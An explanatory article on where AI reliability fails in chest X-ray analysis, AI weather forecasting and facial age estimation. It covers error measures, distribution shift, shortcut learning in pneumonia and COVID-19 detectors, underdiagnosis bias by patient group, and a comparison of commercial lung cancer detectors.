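# Where AI Reliability Fails in Chest X-ray Analysis, Weather Forecasting and Age Verification

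## How the three kinds of system work and how their errors are measured

AI reliability is how closely an artificial intelligence system's performance in everyday use matches what its tests led people to expect. AI systems now do some of the work that people or older computer programs used to do in reading chest X-rays, forecasting the weather and checking whether someone is old enough to buy alcohol or open a social media account. All of these systems rely on machine learning. Developers take a neural network, in effect a very large adjustable formula, and change its settings until its outputs match the known answers in a collection of past examples, called the training data. Nobody writes down the rule that connects an X-ray to pneumonia or a face to an age. Developers then test the network on examples they kept back. Buyers and the public often hear about the score on those examples, but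 the system may not perform as well in a clinic, in a heatwave or on a teenager's phone.

### What goes in, what comes out and who acts on it

An X-ray classifier takes a chest image, as a grid of brightness values, and produces a score for each item on a fixed list of findings, such as pneumonia, a collapsed lung or fluid around the lung. If a score is above a set threshold, the system flags the patient. In a hospital, a radiologist or another clinician acts on the flag, or staff use it to decide which scans to read first. Developers need many correctly labelled images to build such a classifier, and labelling hundreds of thousands by hand is impractical. According to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025), the makers of the large public collections usually extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports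 with text-processing software. This software makes mistakes with phrases such as "no evidence of pneumonia", which name a disease only to rule it out.

A weather forecast begins with a starting state, an estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment. A physics-based model uses equations of atmospheric motion and energy to compute how that state will change. An AI weather model uses a neural network instead of the equations. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical one, Google DeepMind's model of the same name. The model takes two states, the current one and the one from six hours earlier, each with 227 values (temperature, wind, humidity and so on, mostly at many heights) for every point of a global grid with a spacing of about 28 km at the equator. It predicts the state six hours ahead. The program feeds that prediction back in as input, and forty such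 steps make a ten-day forecast. Errors grow with lead time, the interval between the start of a forecast and the moment it describes, because each step builds on the errors of the last. Weather services give the output to human forecasters as one source of guidance among several, which is how NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, presents its own AI models.

AI forecasting still relies on physics-based models. Most AI models learn from ERA5, a reanalysis, or reconstruction of past weather, that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces from observations and a physics-based model. ECMWF also runs its own AI model, AIFS, which has been in full operation since February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) explains that AIFS, like GraphCast, forecasts in six-hour steps, and that in live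 use it starts from a state that ECMWF's physics-based system supplies.

Facial age estimation takes a photograph or video of a face and produces an age in years, without identifying the person. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that face recognition compares two images to see whether they show the same person, whereas age estimation needs one image, which the operator can then delete. The website or shop uses the estimate to decide whether to let the person through. Because estimates can be wrong by years, the threshold is often well above the legal age. With a limit of 18 and a "Challenge-25" rule, for example, anyone with an estimated age of 25 or more goes through, and everyone else has to prove their age in some other way. Methods of checking age are together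 called age assurance, or "age verification" in everyday speech. In the strict sense, age verification means checking age against a document or trusted record. Age inference, another form of age assurance, means guessing a user's age range from account data and behaviour.

### Measures of error

The two basic measures of a yes-or-no detector are sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, because the detector catches more disease but also raises more false alarms. Where to set the threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. In Rafferty and colleagues' example of pneumonia, a miss may delay life-saving treatment, while a false alarm may lead to unnecessary antibiotics and extra expense.

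Neither figure tells a doctor how far to trust a flag. For that one needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the disease, and it depends on prevalence, the share of all the people tested who have it:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a hypothetical detector has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Among 10,000 patients, half of whom are ill, it flags 4,500 of the ill and 500 of the healthy, so its PPV is 90%. If the same detector is used on 10,000 people of whom 140 (1.4%) are ill, it flags 126 of the ill and 986 of the 9,860 healthy, and its PPV drops to about 11%. Staff who were used to nine in ten alarms being correct would now find that only about one in nine is.

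Weather forecasts and age estimates are numbers, so their error is the distance from the true value. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the error, ignoring its direction. The root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors extra weight. Four temperature forecasts that each miss by 2 degrees have an MAE of 2 and an RMSE of 2. If three of the four are perfect and one misses by 8 degrees, the MAE is still 2 but the RMSE is 4.

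Because RMSE squares errors, a model can get a good score partly by flattening the peaks in extreme weather that people most want to know about. Suppose 10 mm of rain falls in one grid square and none in the square next to it. A forecast that puts the storm in the wrong square is 10 mm out in both, for an RMSE of 10. A forecast of no rain at all scores 7.1. A forecast of 5 mm in each square scores 5, the best of the three, though neither square got 5 mm. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, and Moldovan and colleagues note that it leads models trained on squared error to smooth their forecasts at longer lead times.

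Average error is also a poor guide to age checks, but for a different reason. The result of an age check depends only on whether the estimated age reaches the threshold. If the software estimates that one 17-year-old is 9 and another is 25, both estimates are wrong by eight years, but only the second child passes under Challenge-25. Hanaoka and colleagues also consider MAE the wrong measure for this task, because it does not show how many estimates are large overestimates. The two errors that matter are the wrongly accepted minor, who is under the legal age but whose estimated age reaches the threshold, and the wrongly blocked adult, who is old enough but whose estimated age falls below it. ("Blocked" here means stopped at the face check; the adult may still be able to prove their age with a passport.) Hanaoka and colleagues call the accepted minor a false positive, but sources use that term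 differently, so the plain names are safer.

All of these measures compare an output with a reference answer, which can itself be wrong. A classifier that reproduces the labelling software's mistakes will score well against that software's labels. In weather forecasting, Lam and colleagues left rainfall out of their comparison with ECMWF's physics-based forecast because ERA5's rainfall data has known biases.

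### When the data change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Different kinds of shift harm performance in different ways. Here, X stands for the input, such as an image, and Y for the right answer.

**Covariate shift** is a change in the mix of inputs, P(X), while the relation between an input and its answer, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, when a hospital buys a scanner from another manufacturer, the same lungs can produce images with a different contrast. It also affects AI weather models whenever someone improves the system that supplies their starting states. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that, before upgrading its physics-based system in 2026, the centre found that the new starting states harmed AIFS's performance and tested changes to its training to compensate.

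**Different frequency of the condition.** When a detector is moved from an emergency ward to a screening programme, where few people are ill, the frequency of disease, P(Y), falls. If diseased and healthy lungs look the same as before, sensitivity and specificity don't change but the PPV drops sharply, as in the invented example above. In practice the images usually change too, since people who come for screening probably have earlier and fainter disease. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "mixed shift" for cases where frequency and image characteristics change together.

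The relation between input and answer, P(Y|X), can change even if the inputs look the same. *CheXstray* (2022) gives the example of a model that predicts from chest X-rays which COVID patients will die. When treatments improve, a patient whose image once indicated a likely death now has a decent chance of survival, so what the model learned is out of date.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ, as Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) explain in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. If a clinic knows how common the disease is among its new patients, it can correct the probabilities with Bayes' rule. Technicians can reduce differences between scanners by standardising brightness and resolution. But if two hospitals would label the same image differently, Castro and colleagues see no clear fix other than recalibrating the labels or redoing some of them.

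### Shortcuts and external validation

Some shifts do far more harm than their size would suggest, often because the system relies on a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but isn't what the system is supposed to detect. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with cows. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a network that relies on grass to identify cows will miss a cow on a beach.

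The usual test cannot detect this because developers typically split one collection at random into a training part and a test part, so the test cows stand on grass as well. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy collection of stars and moons, in which each shape appears only in certain corners of the picture and the moons are smaller. At least three rules sort the pictures correctly: by shape, by number of white pixels, or by position. All three get the same score if the test pictures come from the same source, but the position rule fails if the shapes are moved.

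External validation applies the same idea to real systems by testing them on data from places or people that supplied none of the training data, such as X-rays from a hospital in another country. This is a stronger test than a random split but not a guarantee, because a second hospital with the same equipment and habits may share the misleading cue. Developers of global weather models have only one atmosphere to test on, so they hold back years of data instead. GraphCast's developers trained it on data from 1979 to 2017 and evaluated it on later data. In *AIFS-SUBS*, Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026) describe a version of AIFS for forecasts up to six weeks ahead, for which they held back 2007 to 2011. They explain that climate change is itself a distribution shift, which is a reason to train on the most recent years, but any year used for training can't be used for testing.

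### What counts as a reliability failure

A reliability failure is performance in use that falls short of what earlier tests led users to expect. A poor three-week weather forecast is therefore not a reliability failure if users already know that such forecasts are barely better than the seasonal average. The definition does include failures hidden by a good average. If an age estimator has an MAE of 2 years for nine users in ten and 7 years for the rest, its overall MAE is 2.5 years, which would lead the second group to expect much smaller errors than they get.

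Distribution shift is only one possible cause. The earlier test may have used bad labels or the wrong measure, or the fault may lie outside the model. An error of the model is a wrong output for the input it received. An error of the procedure arises in the steps around the model, such as setting the threshold, acting on a flag or checking that the input is genuine. If a scan is correctly flagged but then waits a week in a queue, the error is in the procedure. The same is true if a teenager holds a picture of a parent up to the camera and the model accurately estimates the parent's age. Hanaoka and colleagues state that their test covers neither the full age-checking process nor the detection of such attacks. In weather forecasting, the starting state is the obvious candidate for a fault outside the model, since even a perfect model would produce a wrong forecast from inaccurate data about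 today's atmosphere.

The three kinds of system differ a good deal in how soon anyone notices a failure. A weather forecast can be checked against the actual weather once the forecast day arrives. Castro and colleagues observe that medical images in live use arrive without confirmed answers, which makes performance difficult or even impossible to assess. Age checks have much the same problem, because a platform that already knew its users' true ages would not need to estimate them.

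## Chest X-ray detectors that recognised the hospital instead of the disease

X-rays in clinical use arrive without confirmed diagnoses, so a classifier can repeat the same mistake for a long time before anyone in the clinic notices. Researchers who doubted the published scores therefore tested classifiers on images from other hospitals, or grouped the test images by a feature the developers had not recorded. The best-known studies appeared between 2018 and 2021 and examined research models built on large image collections, most of them public, rather than the commercial products that hospitals buy.

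### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

The developers of CheXNet, a 2017 neural network, reported that it detected pneumonia as well as radiologists do. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt the network to test whether it would work at hospitals that had supplied none of its training data. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three US institutions: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a care network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

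They scored the networks by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the table, each row is a network and each column is a set of test images that the network was not trained on.

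| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained on X-rays from a single hospital did worse at the other large hospital than at its own. Neither did significantly worse on the Indiana X-rays, but those included only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to rule out a real drop.

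The network trained on both hospitals, shown in the bottom row, scored 0.931 on the pooled test, far above anything else in the table. But it scored only 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 among NIH patients alone, about the same as the single-hospital networks, so it was no better at finding pneumonia at either hospital. The whole gain came from pairs in which one patient was from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH.

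### Why recognising the hospital raises the score

In the pooled data, about one in three Mount Sinai images is labelled as pneumonia, compared with about one in eighty NIH images. Training adjusts the model to bring its outputs closer to the labels, and raising the output for Mount Sinai images while lowering it for NIH images does this regardless of what the lungs look like. The test images come from the same two hospitals with the same imbalance, so the same adjustment brings the outputs closer to the labels there too.

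Zech and colleagues tested a rule that ignored the images and ranked patients only by how common pneumonia was at their hospital. Its AUC on the pooled test was 0.861, higher than either single-hospital network achieved on patients from its own hospital.

Simple arithmetic reproduces that number. By a rough count from the published figures, about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the patients without pneumonia came from the NIH. Draw one patient from each group:

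- In about 74% of draws (0.92 × 0.80), the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH, and the rule ranks them correctly.
- In about 25%, both come from the same hospital. The rule gives them equal scores, which counts as half a success and adds about 12 points.
- In the remaining 1 to 2%, the rule ranks them the wrong way round.

The total is about 86%, an AUC of 0.86.

A network can exploit this only if the pixels show where an image was taken. Zech and colleagues confirmed that they do by training another network to identify the hospital, which it did correctly for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, since hospitals use different tokens. Covering the tokens would not have solved the problem, because much of the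 rest of the image also identified the hospital. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough on their own to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. They suspected that this was due to small differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

Training and testing at a single hospital does not avoid the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors on 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with their brightness inverted. The researchers discovered the inversion only when they looked through the images themselves. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the make of the scanner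 helped predict the diagnosis.

### Varying the frequency of pneumonia

A network's ability to identify the hospital does not prove that the pneumonia detector used this information. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues assembled five artificial groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how those cases were divided between the hospitals. If the detector relied only on signs of disease in the lungs, the division should have made little difference.

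| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC on new patients from the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the disease was equally frequent at each hospital, the hospital gave no clue to the diagnosis, and the internal score of 0.739 was close to the Indiana score of 0.732. As the hospital became a stronger clue, the internal score rose and the Indiana score fell. A developer who picked the network with the best internal score would have picked the one with the lowest score in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because they are based on 39 cases, but the gap between internal and external scores was statistically significant in all four unbalanced groups and absent in the balanced one.

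This experiment is stronger evidence for the shortcut than the comparison between real hospitals, because the hospitals also differed in other ways. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's reports also used a looser standard than the labelling at the other two sites, counting pneumonia as present if the radiologist explicitly mentioned it as a possibility. Some of the drop in performance between the NIH and Mount Sinai may therefore reflect this difference in labelling.

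The pooled network's score of 0.815 in Indiana was the best of the three, although the uncertainty ranges overlap, so pooling the hospitals was not in itself a mistake. The problem was that its 0.931 on the pooled test created an expectation it did not meet in Indiana. With the threshold set to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases in each test, its specificity was 71% on the pooled test and 23% in Indiana, where it would have flagged about 2,900 people without pneumonia to find 38 of the 39 who had it. Its positive predictive value (PPV) fell from 28% to 1.3%. By the PPV formula, the lower frequency of pneumonia in Indiana would alone have reduced it to about 3%, and the lower specificity accounts for the rest.

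### COVID-19 detectors

All the hospitals in Zech and colleagues' data had pneumonia cases. In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers used far more imbalanced data. They took COVID-positive images from one source and COVID-negative images from another, so a network could label every image correctly just by recognising its source.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) investigated what such detectors learn. The paper was first a preprint, and the researchers' computer science department at the University of Washington announced its publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* the following year (Allen School, 2021). The researchers trained the same type of network as several published detectors, on data assembled in the same way. The positive images were 408 X-rays from 262 patients, taken from an online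 collection that volunteers had gathered largely from figures in scientific papers. The negative images were 112,120 X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, all taken before the pandemic.

In the preprint, the network's AUC was 0.992 on held-back images from these two sources and 0.76 on X-rays from Valencia in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues describe this as a loss of half the predictive performance, which makes sense if one measures from 0.5, the AUC of random guessing, because the network's margin above chance fell from 0.49 to 0.26.

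They also ran the test in the other direction, with a training set that looked much safer because its positive and negative images came from the same Spanish region and the same research team had published both. The network trained on it scored 0.995 internally but only 0.70 on the first dataset. The two Spanish collections still differed in ways a network could detect. The negative images came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, and the collections covered different periods.

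Performance can also fall on outside data for other reasons, and DeGrave and colleagues checked two of them. The network might have been so complex that it relied on irrelevant detail, but much simpler models showed the same gap. "COVID-positive" might also have meant different things in the two datasets. X-rays printed in scientific papers tend to show visible signs of disease, whereas the Spanish patients were positive by laboratory test and might have had normal-looking lungs. The gap remained when the researchers counted only those Spanish images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

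They then located the cues in three stages, starting with saliency maps, which show how much each pixel contributes to the network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left-or-right markers, arrows drawn on the image, its edges and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't normally look for COVID-19 in any of these places.

A saliency map shows which parts of an image the network relies on, but not which features it uses there. For the second stage, the researchers trained generative adversarial networks, in which one network alters images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They trained the first network to turn COVID-negative images into convincing COVID-positive ones, and the reverse, so its changes reveal differences between the two collections. It made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect,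 but it also frequently added or removed the markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. The COVID-19 detectors reliably classified the altered images as the opposite of the originals.

In the third stage, the researchers tested the cues directly by swapping the left-or-right markers between a positive and a negative image and changing nothing else. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive image, which divides them by about 280. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size; none had as large an effect on the positive image, and only four did on the negative one. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to its top corners, where they tended to appear in the positive collection, raised the odds about 700-fold. These figures come from individual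 images, so they show that the cues could change a result but not how often they did.

External validation would have exposed most of this, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that it cannot expose shortcuts that work at many hospitals. For example, a network can detect a patient's sex, and whether the rays passed through the chest from front to back or from back to front, even in X-rays from hospitals it wasn't trained on. If COVID-19 is more common among men at both the training hospital and the test hospital, a network that detects men will do better than chance at both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from real signs of disease. They inferred this from several experiments and did not measure the share directly.

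Later work has looked for such flaws in the images before anyone trains a detector. In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* described networks that test whether sharpness or contrast alone can separate the COVID-positive from the COVID-negative images in a collection. The networks could separate them this way in COVIDx, an early public collection compiled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of those three supplied the Spanish COVID-positive images in DeGrave and colleagues' training set, which had produced a network that failed elsewhere. The two results are compatible because the tests covered only sharpness and contrast, and because DeGrave and colleagues had added negative images from another collection.

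### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

Shortcuts that are present at every hospital are especially hard to catch, and chest drains are the standard example. In pneumothorax, air escapes into the space around a lung and the lung collapses. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. If most of the pneumothorax images in a collection were taken after treatment, a network can score well by finding tubes.

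*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports this pattern in the NIH images. A radiologist on the team reviewed the errors of a CheXNet-style network that Zech had made public and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain. He then checked the pneumothorax cases in the test set and found a drain visible in 80% of them. The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

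Patients without a drain are the ones who need a detector, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill and patients with a drain are already diagnosed and under a doctor's care. The overall AUC of 0.87 did not reveal the problem because treated patients dominated the average. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification: a single label covers several kinds of case that nobody has marked separately, and good results on the common kind hide poor results on a rarer and perhaps more dangerous one.

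The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 does not prove that the network was detecting drains. Cases without a drain may also have been smaller or fainter collapses, which are harder to see, and their labels may have been less reliable. Subtle disease can produce the same pattern without a shortcut. In another of the team's tests, a network for hip fractures caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Separating the explanations for pneumothorax would require adding or erasing a drain while leaving the rest of the image unchanged, much as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers. Whichever explanation is right, the detector performs worse on patients whose collapsed lung has not been treated.

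Testing at a second hospital might not reveal this problem, because doctors everywhere use drains. Zech and colleagues had warned a year earlier that a detector relying on common medical practice could keep its score from one hospital to the next and still fail in an emergency department, where patients arrive untreated. A radiologist's attention to the errors and a new label for the test images exposed the failure. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried a less laborious method, in which a computer sorted the pneumothorax images into clusters according to the network's internal representation of them, and then compared the clusters' error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. The same method failed to separate the relevant subsets in a collection of bone and joint X-rays, so it may help a human reviewer but can't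 replace one.

### Missed disease by patient group

Average scores can also hide differences between groups of patients. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied networks trained on each of three large public collections, from Boston, Stanford and the NIH, and on all three combined. The combined set held 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. The networks could also output "no finding", meaning the image showed none of the listed diseases. The researchers defined underdiagnosis as a "no finding" result for a patient labelled as having a disease. They considered this the most harmful error in a system that decides which patients a doctor sees first, because a patient wrongly classed as healthy goes to the back of the queue.

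In the Boston data, the only collection with information on race and insurance, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups. For example, Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women. The Stanford and combined data also showed higher rates for women and younger patients. In the NIH data, the rates were instead highest for men and for patients over 80, although the test set had few images of patients that old. The NIH Clinical Center is also unusual because it admits only patients with an illness that its researchers are studying.

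Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues considered whether the networks were simply less accurate for these groups. If so, the networks should have classed both more sick patients as healthy and more healthy patients as sick. Instead, groups with more of the first error generally had fewer of the second. The researchers concluded that the networks leaned towards classing underserved patients as healthy, possibly amplifying an existing bias in medical care.

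Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker disputed this interpretation in a published reply. They argued that label errors and differences in disease prevalence could produce part of the gap, and that a test set split at random from the training data has the same flaws.

The argument about disease frequency is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 older patients are ill, but only 200 of 1,000 younger ones. A network that has learned this difference will give younger patients lower scores for disease, all else being equal. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues applied one threshold to everybody, so more of the sick young patients will fall below it, along with more of the healthy ones:

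| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 600 | 200 |
| Ill but classed as healthy | 120 (20%) | 60 (30%) |
| Healthy | 400 | 800 |
| Healthy but classed as ill | 100 (25%) | 80 (10%) |
| Share of "healthy" results that are wrong | 29% | 8% |

The younger group has more underdiagnosis and fewer false alarms, a pattern that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took as a sign of selective bias. Yet a "healthy" result is far more trustworthy for a younger patient than for an older one. The same reversal appeared in their own data, where a smaller share of "no finding" results were wrong for women than for men, and for the young than for the old. They attributed this to differences in disease frequency.

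Label errors can also widen the measured gap. Suppose 200 patients in a group are ill and the network misses 40 of them, a rate of 20%. If the labelling software has also marked 50 healthy patients as ill, and the network correctly classes 45 of those as healthy, the study will count 85 misses among 250 "ill" patients, or 34%. But label errors can also hide underdiagnosis. If doctors overlook disease in Black patients more often, they will report those patients as healthy, and a network that repeats the doctors' mistakes will appear to be right. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had checked how accurate the labelling software was in different groups. Without an independent check on the diagnoses, one cannot tell whether the true gap is smaller or larger than the measured one.

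A group's mix of diseases also affects how many of its patients the networks miss. Missed patients were more likely than other sick patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have fluid around the lung, so a group with more of the hard-to-see conditions would have more misses even if the network detected each condition equally well in every group.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that a higher miss rate disadvantages a group even when a lower frequency of disease explains it. The argument is a good one where a hospital wants to use such a network to prioritise patients, because the missed patients are ill whatever the cause. The cause matters more for deciding what to fix. If the shared threshold is responsible, a different threshold for each group would equalise the miss rates, but it would produce more false alarms in some groups and require the hospital to know every patient's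 group. If the labels are wrong, changing the threshold only adjusts the network to a faulty reference.

### Whether fairness corrections survive a move

Earlier research had found that networks can infer a patient's demographic characteristics, such as race, from a chest X-ray, so they might use these characteristics as shortcuts to a diagnosis. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this on data that included six chest X-ray collections from around the world. They found that disease classifiers do use demographic information, and that developers can train a network in ways that remove much of the resulting gap between groups. The correction worked on patients from the same source as the training data, but the network that was fairest on those patients was often not the fairest at another hospital.

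Zech and colleagues found the same failure with accuracy. A correction fitted to one hospital's patients depends on how disease, age, sex and race are correlated there, and those correlations vary between hospitals. Yang and colleagues found that the networks whose internal representations contained the least demographic information tended to stay fairest in new settings. Developers can look for this trait when they have no data from the destination hospital, but it is only a tendency and does not replace a test on that hospital's patients.

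### Models of 2025 and 2026

Many newer systems are foundation models, large networks that developers train on broad collections of data and then apply to many tasks. One kind, the vision-language model, learns from images together with text such as radiologists' reports, and does not depend on a fixed list of labels as CheXNet did. There is limited evidence so far that this wider training makes models less likely to rely on the old shortcuts.

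In 2025, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* repeated the underdiagnosis analysis on such a model and reported a difference of around 20% in the underdiagnosis rate between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 in the Boston collection. Each group had more than 25,000 women or images, so chance is an unlikely explanation. As in the 2021 study, groups with more of one error had less of the other. The same objection therefore applies. Women over 80 and women under 40 differ greatly in how often they are ill and which illnesses they have, and the comparison cannot separate the model's behaviour from these differences.

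*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) addresses that objection by using test images with the same combination of findings and labels for every demographic group, so that a group with more of the difficult diagnoses could not appear to suffer from bias for that reason alone. The researchers tested both general-purpose models and ones adapted to medicine. They emphasise that failure depends on the diagnosis, since a model with an acceptable average can still fail badly on a particular finding. This is hidden stratification again, at the level of whole diseases instead of varieties within one. Software had extracted the main collection's labels from reports, so the researchers repeated their main result on a pneumothorax collection in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax on the image.

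The old collections are still in use. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes software agents that write the code for a medical classifier from a clinician's instructions. One resulting model was a "debiased" pneumothorax detector, trained on 86,524 images from the same NIH collection in which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found the drains. The evaluation was more demanding than was usual in 2017. It included 2,201 images from an outside collection and a check of whether the detector relied on the areas where experts had marked the collapse, which can expose a detector that gets the right answer from the wrong part of the image.

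*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) says that more data will not necessarily solve the problem. It describes shortcuts as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found many COVID-19 models but hardly any fit for clinical use. Zech and colleagues' experiment shows why size alone is not enough. All five of their artificial groups had 20,000 patients, but the scores in Indiana depended on how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals.

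## Seven commercial lung cancer detectors tested on the same patients

Hospitals read X-rays with finished commercial products rather than research networks such as CheXNet. They have little help in choosing among these products because each company publishes results on its own selection of patients. AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* reports that there are more than 300 AI devices for radiology. It covers a study published in *Radiology* in May 2026, in which Ahmed Maiter and colleagues at Sheffield Teaching Hospitals in England ran seven products on the same chest X-rays: Annalise Enterprise CXR (Australia), ChestView and TechCare Chest (both France), InferRead DR Chest (China), ChestEye (Lithuania), qXR (India) and Rayscape CXR (Romania).

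### The patients and the reference standard

*Commercial AI Varies in Lung Cancer Detection* used consecutive X-rays, taken from July 2020 to February 2021, of adults whose GPs had sent them for a chest X-ray for any reason. It excluded repeat images of the same person and anyone who had opted out of the use of their data, which left 5,235 people with a median age of 60. Cancer was about as rare in this Sheffield sample as earlier research had found it to be among people whom British GPs refer, whereas companies often test on samples deliberately chosen to include many cancers.

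The researchers used the decisions of the hospital's lung cancer team, specialists who settle each diagnosis together, as the reference answer. They followed the team's records until August 2021, so a cancer found some months after the X-ray still counted. The team confirmed lung cancer in 1.6% of the patients. In 72 patients (1.4% of the whole group), the tumour was visible on the X-ray, at least to someone who already knew the diagnosis. The results below treat only these 72 as cancers to find, which is fair to the software but leaves about a dozen people whose cancer did not show on the X-ray out of the sensitivity figures.

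### Turning different outputs into yes or no

Each company has its own list of findings, which rarely includes "lung cancer", so the researchers had to decide which of a product's outputs counted as a positive result. They defined two standard yes-or-no answers, "tumour" and "cancer". All seven products had an output that could serve as the answer for tumour, but only two had one for cancer. Six of the seven products also gave a continuous score.

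This step can change the result a great deal. *Prevalence of AI findings on Chest X-ray in patients with lung cancer* reports how often AI software marked each of 19 findings on these patients' X-rays. It marked a nodule (a small round spot) in 32.7% of patients and an opacity (any abnormally white area) in 83.4%. Software like this misses about two in three cancers if only "nodule" counts as a yes. Counting "opacity" catches most of them, but also flags 45.4% of everyone referred for an X-ray.

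AuntMinnie's article includes examples from Sheffield that show the same difficulty. An 86-year-old woman's X-ray had a textbook sign of cancer, but three products reported nothing. Another product outlined the right area but labelled it as a collapsed segment of lung, and nothing else in its output suggested cancer. One product labelled a 77-year-old woman's two nodules as an infection. A doctor might still have spotted the problem by looking at the outline, but trusting the label might have led them to prescribe antibiotics.

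### How far apart the products were

The table gives the results for tumour detection, with the 72 visible cancers as the reference. The PPV of the radiologists' reports is calculated from their other figures.

| Measure | Range across the seven products | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 20.8% to 77.8% | 59.7% |
| Specificity | 58.9% to 98.4% | 98.6% |
| PPV | 1.5% to 28.4% | about 37% |
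| Accuracy (share of all answers that were right) | 58.7% to 97.5% | 98.1% |

The lowest figures in the table may belong to different products, and so may the highest, because higher sensitivity tends to come with lower specificity. According to RT Medical, which summarised the study for managers, the paper anonymised the results, so buyers cannot look up a particular brand.

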